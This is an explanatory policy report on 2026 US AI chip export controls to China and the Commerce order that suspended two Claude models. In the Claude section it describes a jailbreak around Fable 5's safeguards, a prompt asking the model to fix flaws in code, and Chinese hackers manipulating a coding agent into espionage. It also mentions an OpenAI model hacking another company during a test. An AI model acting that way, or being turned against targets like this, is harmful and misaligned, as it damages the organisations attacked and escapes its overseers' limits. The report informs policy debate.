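The volume cap is based on all the H200s American customers have received since the chip went on sale, which makes it looser than it may sound. If American customers have received a million, Nvidia can send 500,000 to China, even if those customers have since moved on to Blackwell.

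The laboratory can confirm how fast a chip is, but BIS depends mostly on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter to know who will use it. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, though it had struggled for years to find out who was using chips in China. One condition may also be unworkable. It bars cloud companies from passing on the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read strictly, this would stop a company such as Alibaba from publishing a model trained on H200s, and Chinese companies routinely publish models.

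In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), its head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the policy, saying that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem." In April 2025 officials had treated the much weaker H20 as a supercomputing risk.

### Are the payments legal?

The 15 per cent payment seems to conflict with the US Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports, and with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which bars fees for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that a harbour tax could not apply to exports because it rose with the value of the cargo rather than with the cost of the services the government provided. Nvidia's payment has the same defect because it is a share of revenue.

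The best defence of the 15 per cent payment is that Nvidia agreed to it voluntarily, in exchange for a licence the government could have refused. That might not satisfy a court, since a company's consent does not give officials a power that a statute denies them. But a lawsuit needs a plaintiff with an injury, and Nvidia, the company paying the money, wanted the arrangement most. The administration also never published a regulation requiring the payment.

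The administration used a more careful method for the H200. The new review policy applies only to exports from the United States, and chips shipped to China directly from abroad still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States, where the laboratory tests them, before sending them to China. The government charges a 25 per cent tariff when the chips enter the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule.

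The Constitution allows import tariffs, and the president imposed this one under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which covers imports that threaten national security. A challenger could argue that the tariff is in substance an export tax, because these chips enter the country only to be re-exported. The security reasoning is also strained, because officials have to argue that importing the H200 threatens national security even though selling the same chip to China improves it.

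Whatever their legal status, the payments do not make the chips safer in Chinese hands. They can reduce sales a little by raising the price, but they also give the government a financial reason to approve more sales. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, raised this objection in August 2025.

### How many chips reached China

By May 2026 Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips, for a maximum of one million in total. But in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

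Beijing was the main obstacle. In January, Sacks was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By July, Chinese officials were telling companies that they could have limited quantities to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total, but should run the models on Chinese processors. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in August, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%*). Most of the chips the United States allowed each company reportedly had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

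That may help explain a stockpile of H200s in Hong Kong, which has its own customs but is treated as part of China under US export rules. Two people familiar with the matter put the stockpile at about 600,000 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). By then, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and small quantities had also come in through intermediaries.

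The estimate of 600,000 stockpiled chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. In the previous quarter, H200 sales to China were less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue, or about 36,000 chips at most. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the estimate is too high. The number officially brought into the mainland was probably in the tens of thousands.

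On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not say why. Huang had resigned the week before, during the dispute over Megaspeed and suspected diversion of chips, and was back as chief executive by early December. On 20 November Bessent said no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

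### The case for selling

Huang and Sacks argue that the United States leads in AI partly because the world's programmers write for Nvidia's chips. A large share of AI researchers are Chinese. As long as they use Nvidia's CUDA software, the models they publish run best on American hardware, which gives customers in other countries a reason to buy it. If Washington bans the chips, those researchers have to make Huawei's software work. Once they have, Huawei can sell a complete alternative to Brazil or Indonesia, and lifting the ban would not reverse that.

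The case for selling is also financial, because a chip designer funds its next generation of chips from sales of the current one. Huang has put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, and every order that goes to Huawei instead helps fund a competitor's engineering. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this view, selling chips a generation or two behind the best keeps the American lead, earns money from China and leaves Washington something to withhold in a crisis.

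This argument is close to the one Khan and Flynn made in 2020, and to the Treasury's position in the Biden administration. But Khan and Flynn wanted China dependent while the threat of a cut-off was still unused. By 2026 the United States had carried it out three times, in 2022, 2023 and April 2025, and the commerce secretary had said on television that the aim was addiction. Chinese officials therefore had clear evidence of the risks of dependence.

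### The case against selling

Opponents reply that China has plenty of engineers, data and electricity but is short of chips. SMIC still has no EUV machines, and Chinese companies struggle to get high-bandwidth memory. Every H200 therefore eases the one shortage that money and talent cannot quickly fix. A country with more chips can also run more copies of a trained model, for more users or more military tasks, and use them to speed up research on the next one.

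On this argument, the sales would not hurt Huawei much either. Huawei can already sell nearly everything it makes, and Beijing can order companies to buy from it. American chips would supplement Huawei's rather than replace them, so China would gain computing power and keep its domestic chip industry.

### Testing the arguments

Estimates of Chinese output favour the opponents. Lutnick's figure for 2025 was about 200,000 advanced chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C does roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a total processing performance of 12,800. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of them in 2026. On those figures, and counting each of the 200,000 as a 910C:

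| Chips | Number | Combined total processing performance |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese output in 2025 | 200,000 | 2.6 billion |
| Huawei's reported plan for the 910C in 2026 | 600,000 | 7.7 billion |
| H200s reportedly in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 9.5 billion |
| Most H200s that ten companies could buy | 1,000,000 | 15.8 billion |

The American approvals would have let China buy about six times what it produced in 2025, and twice what Huawei hoped to make in 2026. If 600,000 H200s could all be connected and ran at 40 per cent utilisation, they could repeat the largest known training run in about 24 days. The table leaves out memory, where the H200 has a further advantage.

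Prices also suggest a shortage. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

The supporters' claim about funding research looks weak so far. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in the year to July 2026 with almost no H200 sales to China. A Chinese market of $50 billion a year would be worth having but would add only about 13 per cent to Nvidia's existing revenue, before the government took its quarter of the H200 sales.

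Their claim that Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia is better supported. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful but legal to export, and are together listed at more than $35 billion. The orders also suggest that the United States can keep some Chinese customers on Nvidia's software without selling them the H200.

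The greatest difficulty for the dependence argument is that Beijing can limit how much China depends on American chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, told Technopolis News that the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. Chinese officials allowed H200s for training but reserved running models for domestic processors. This gave China help where it needed it most and still gave Huawei customers, the opposite of what American officials had hoped for.

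But Beijing's refusals also weaken the other side's argument, since a government desperate for computing power would not normally leave hundreds of thousands of chips in a warehouse. Beijing may have refused them partly because Chinese companies had other sources. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. On 16 November Washington barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that this could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, at least 18 times what it earned from licensed sales to China in its best quarter. If that estimate is even roughly right, the argument over the H200 concerned the smaller part of China's supply.

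### Congress

Presidents have controlled chip exports with little interference from Congress, which gave BIS broad powers in 2018. Members of both parties began trying to take some of that power back in 2025. Their first attempt, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill. (Weeks later BIS put a similar protection for American customers into the H200 rule.)

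The AI OVERWATCH Act goes further. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it after Trump's H200 announcement, and the committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. In July, Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, got it into the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Supporters chose that bill because Congress passes a defence bill every year.

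Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described it and two related measures as they stood in early December:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres.
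- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron, after giving allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

The H200 would remain available case by case, since it is a generation older than Blackwell. The tracking requirement may also make the dependence strategy harder to carry out, because Chinese regulators had cited an earlier tracking proposal as a reason to distrust the H20.

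In July, Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September, Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Their position had weakened by 3 December, when Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee about Nvidia's compliance with export rules and acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with its chips into China. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had "hired dozens of lobbyists" against the earlier bill and asked why he now supported this one.

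Shortly before the hearing, Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, had given the last approval negotiators needed to add all three measures to the defence bill. The House's final text included them, and by 9 December Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). If Trump then signs it, he will be unable until at least mid-2028 to offer China even the weakened Blackwell he described in August 2025, provided BIS counts the chip as Blackwell-class.

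## The June 2026 export order on two Claude models

Until June 2026, the United States tried to hold back foreign AI by restricting hardware, apart from an unenforced control on model weights in the diffusion rule. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, the tool that had stopped H20 sales fourteen months earlier. He told the company that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

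### Hacking skills and a voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic had shared an earlier version of Mythos only with selected partners because it was so good at hacking. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that this version found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser on its own. Public models were improving too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March that, in eighteen months, the best of them had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company's network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65.

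Anthropic was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company as a security risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

In early May the White House was considering an executive order on reviewing new models before release. One option was a formal government review. Some officials preferred to give the government first access to the models without the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, wanted companies to release models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

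The White House chose the weaker option. It invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, after a few last-minute calls, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026). David Sacks, who had already left his post as Trump's AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns. Trump signed an order privately on 2 June.

The order gave the Treasury and two cybersecurity agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. They also had to design a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order expressly ruled out any licensing or preclearance of AI models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) points out. Ten days later, Lutnick imposed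 a licence requirement on two Claude models.

### From the letter to the withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable, smaller AI systems called classifiers screen for dangerous requests, such as ones about hacking, and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before the launch, and officials had approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

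Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The White House learned of it, and Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He required an "individually-validated license" before any foreign national could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

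The letter did not restrict Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A French engineer on a work visa in Ohio might use Fable through the same company account as an American colleague, and Anthropic could not tell them apart by internet address or payment card. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic could comply only by shutting out everyone. Its other models stayed available.

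That weekend more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including some government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of institutions at any time.

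Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes some sense, because officials could vet 100 institutions but not the hundreds of millions of people Anthropic had offered Fable to. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the offices intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed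 the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 organisations on 26 June, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. DW reported that the company said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, ran further tests while OpenAI kept engineers in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made the full release on 9 July.

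When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission, a White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted." This was legally correct, since OpenAI had received a request, not a letter. But OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose its two best models overnight and had good reason to think Lutnick could do the same to GPT-5.6.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

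Lutnick's letter cited two powers. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence for items that might serve military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before.

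The military-intelligence power fits the order badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that the provision concerns particular users in particular countries, while Lutnick restricted every foreign national. A British hospital therefore needed the same licence as a Chinese spy agency. The paper also pointed out that Lutnick did not explain what military intelligence work the models would make possible.

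Commerce also had to treat the use of a model as an export. The "deemed export" rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. An American firm may therefore need the same licence to show a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer in California as to send it to Shanghai. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons.

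Someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer. Rozenshtein separated three things that the government might be trying to control.

The weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable. Controlling them would therefore mainly affect the foreign employees who work with them, and Rozenshtein warned that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

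A second possibility is that the export was the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled. If Fable wrote a working attack for a user in Moscow, Anthropic might well have exported it. On this theory the government could restrict dangerous answers, but a recipe or a spreadsheet formula would not need a licence. The letter also named the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their answers might help someone build.

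Only the third theory, that access itself is an export, would justify the whole order, but it is also the hardest to defend. BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote use of controlled technology under export law, which suggests its members doubted that existing law already covered such use.

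Commerce's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which a developer sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of this. If enough answers let a competitor copy a model's abilities, selling access starts to resemble a slow release of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answered with a comparison to ordinary software, where the deemed export rule does not cover the version that customers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. That comparison applies mainly to foreigners inside the United States. But distillation also requires heavy use, so Commerce could have addressed it by limiting bulk access from abroad.

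Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review essay called the order's backing "novel and uncertain". The ban on ordinary users inside the United States seems the weakest part. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court had little left to decide.

### The argument over the jailbreak

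Lutnick had given no technical details, so the two sides argued in public posts and interviews. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or take the model down. He said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials were separately worried about Mythos because Anthropic had given it to a partner they considered too close to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

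Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same code, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do this too, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

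These are the company's own tests, but they are much more specific than anything officials said in public. If the results are right, a foreign spy could have gotten everything this jailbreak provided from a Chinese model.

The government had better grounds for worrying about what the next jailbreak might expose. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable was the same model with safeguards. In November 2025 the company had disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had manipulated its coding agent into doing most of the work of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. An official who knew this and heard that one safeguard had failed could reasonably fear that others would. But an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and the order did not bar Americans from using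 Fable because export law gave Lutnick power only over foreigners.

It is also unclear how much chance Anthropic had to respond. The person close to the company told Reuters that the administration had contacted Anthropic on the Friday of the letter. If that was the first warning, the company had a few hours at most to respond.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that some people suspected officials were singling out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. The request to OpenAI two weeks later counts against that suspicion, since officials had the same worry about a competitor's model. Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties three days after launching.

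### Trump's allies divide

Sacks at first presented the order as a reluctant step, writing that the administration hoped to lift it "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026). He sounded more alarmed after the request to OpenAI. He wrote that Trump had decided a year earlier to win the AI race by favouring innovation, and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril."

Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* found that investors and executives disagreed about the government's involvement. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called it "hugely bearish", because AI companies are worth less if officials can delay their best products. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, thought government involvement was important if it could balance safety against access. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted clear rules and complained of a "moving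 target". CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

Much of this disagreement depends on how close the Chinese laboratories are, since a delay does more harm if a competitor can use it to catch up. Axios cited two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already matched the best American ones on cybersecurity, but a joint British and American government test in July found a clear gap. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3, the leading Chinese open model, failed to gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models averaged about 20 successes. On a simulated company network, though, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, against six or seven times for the strongest closed models. With a gap of that size, the United States could probably tolerate the two or three weeks that Fable and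 GPT-5.6 lost. Repeated or open-ended delays would be a bigger risk.

### Kessler's testimony

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. BIS does not need formal approval from Defense, State or Energy to send an is-informed letter, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler said CAISI, not BIS, assesses the risks of models. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the problem with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

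Jayapal objected that the government was enforcing the law case by case. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that applied to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican from Texas, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

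Four other House members, two from each party, had already raised a more technical objection in a letter to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Kessler's answer explains why BIS could send its own letter without a review, but it does not obviously cover the emerging-technology power, which Lutnick had also cited.

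Defenders of the order could point to its speed. The usual licensing process can take 90 days, which is far too long if a public model really has become a weapon, and a Commerce spokesman, Benno Kass, stressed that the department had resolved its concerns about Mythos in two weeks. But in an emergency the NSC staff can call a meeting within hours. Someone there might have pointed out that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so a ban on foreigners would also cut off American companies and agencies that used Mythos to defend their networks.

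### The terms and the missing rule

Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He said Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

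Anthropic said it had promised government evaluators earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, along with company staff and computing power to help test them. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. The company said it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

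Much of this resembles what Trump's June order had invited companies to do. Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." Participation remains voluntary, but a company that declines now has to consider what happened to Fable.

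By early December 2026, no general rule on access to AI models had followed. In July, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI model hacked another company during a test. On 4 August, the White House reviewed a draft of the voluntary framework with major AI companies but did not plan to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Developers who were not at the meeting therefore could not know what the government would test for.

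The November rule on data centres with Chinese customers restricts the supply of chips, so BIS does not have to treat each remote session as an export. In the same rule, BIS formally removed the diffusion rule's classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That classification was the only entry on the control list written for AI models, and its removal left private letters, the method BIS had actually used.

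Foreign governments and investors have had to plan for the possibility of another such letter. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that few countries can afford to do that, and advise the rest to negotiate guarantees of access and keep open models in reserve. In October Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that government actions could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

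## The dispute over Megaspeed and diverted Nvidia chips, 2026

In 2026 cabinet members also argued about Nvidia chips that may have reached Chinese users without a licence, unlike the H20s and H200s that Nvidia sold to China under licence. Much of the argument was about the company Megaspeed and whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was holding up action that President Donald Trump had already approved.

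### The company and the investigation

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based data-centre business with affiliates in Malaysia and Thailand. Nvidia is one of its suppliers, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). American investigators suspect Megaspeed may have routed restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China, as ChinaTechNews reported in *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

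The official account comes mainly from a joint statement that the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published on 17 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed to check how it was using its chips. They also interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

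Megaspeed denies breaking any law. According to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), the company told the Associated Press on 15 November that Alice Huang had left on 30 August 2025 and that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) found no reports of criminal charges against the company as of 24 November.

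Accounts differ on why Commerce's own inquiry stopped. *The New York Times* reported on 9 November that Commerce had halted it in 2025 after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators and told them a senior Commerce official had agreed to this. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) identifies the official as Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Commerce officials denied that anyone senior had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or had interfered. EconoTimes gives a more ordinary reason in the title of its article, *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since Justice might have asked for the pause to keep the contact with Nvidia from tainting a criminal case.

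In the joint statement, the departments described the handover as a normal step after the visit to Megaspeed. They credited Lutnick's leadership and said the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. That enforcement record does not explain why Megaspeed was still allowed to buy American technology 17 months after the visit.

### Renting chips abroad

Since October 2023 a company headquartered in China had needed a licence to receive advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but a Singaporean company could buy them without one, install them in Malaysia and rent them over the internet to a customer in Shanghai. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power remotely was not subject to its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

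Sending a restricted chip to China without a licence was already illegal, but letting a Chinese company use the same chip remotely was generally legal. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of illegally sending chips to China. Legal remote access made such shipments harder to police, because a data centre abroad had a lawful reason to buy far more chips than local customers could use.

Subsidiaries were another gap in the export controls because BIS had suspended its 2025 rule on affiliates of listed companies. The one-year suspension began in November 2025, less than two weeks after Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea. On 9 November 2026, with the Megaspeed dispute in the news, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026)).

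### Three approvals

The public account of what cabinet members said to one another comes from Axios, which relied on six unnamed high-level sources. Some had heard the discussions, and others had only been briefed on them.

According to those sources, Trump and other officials received a highly classified memo in May 2026 about a relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Alice Huang, whom American intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. Jensen Huang later acknowledged an affair. Beijing has denied the allegation about Alice Huang, and 黃 reported in mid-November that the Justice Department had not determined whether it was true. Axios describes Alice Huang as a Megaspeed employee, but Megaspeed says she had left the previous August.

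The memo was relevant to policy because Jensen Huang had lobbied Trump in person to allow chip sales to China. Their personal relationship gave officials a reason to ask whose advice the president was getting, though it does not show that Huang's arguments were wrong or that he knew of any diversion.

At a later meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and White House officials pressed Lutnick and Kessler to act against suspected diversion. One source said "they were refusing." Axios reports that Trump approved action in May and again in August, and that Commerce took none either time.

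### The Situation Room and the Oval Office

On Thursday 5 November, Lutnick met in the Situation Room with Bessent, Hegseth, US trade representative Jamieson Greer, and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser. According to Axios' sources, Bessent asked why Commerce had not imposed the controls, particularly on Megaspeed, and the others sided with him. Lutnick seemed to agree but then said under his breath, "I need to check with the president."

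The others took this as a sign of more delay. One official said Lutnick had previously met Trump in private to change his mind about the limits. Someone therefore suggested seeing the president that day, and at about 5 p.m. they all went to the Oval Office.

Trump called Elon Musk, whom Axios describes as his tech adviser, and Musk supported the controls. Lutnick warned that they "will start a trade war with China", and the others answered that China was already doing what he feared. Trump told them, "Let's get it done." Once they were outside, Lutnick offered to come back with some options, but the others told him that the decision had been made and he should carry it out. He had not done so when Axios published its account on 11 November.

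In 2022, Jake Sullivan used the Situation Room to work through how an AI race with China might go. Four years later, cabinet secretaries met there to make a colleague carry out a policy the president had already approved twice. They presented every view to Trump, including the dissent, as the interagency process is meant to do, but only Commerce could put the decision into effect.

A Commerce spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other claims. The accounts of the memo, the three approvals, the call to Musk and all the remarks in both rooms come from the unnamed sources, most of whom seem to favour the controls. Lutnick might describe the same conversations as an attempt to get the details right.

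The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later supported part of the account. Its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, a strange thing for an agency to announce about its own regulation. The release does not confirm what anyone said on 5 November, but it fits a dispute in which Bessent and Rubio wanted the rule and Lutnick did not.

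### The rule of 16 November

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and BIS released the rule four days later. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, because Trump had reportedly approved action twice before the scandal became public and Wiley's lawyers described the rule as "long-awaited".

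The rule's text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers throughout to "super intelligence" because a presidential order had adopted that term in place of "artificial intelligence". Its main terms are:

- **Data centres.** A company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to such a company's subsidiary. BIS will review applications case by case.
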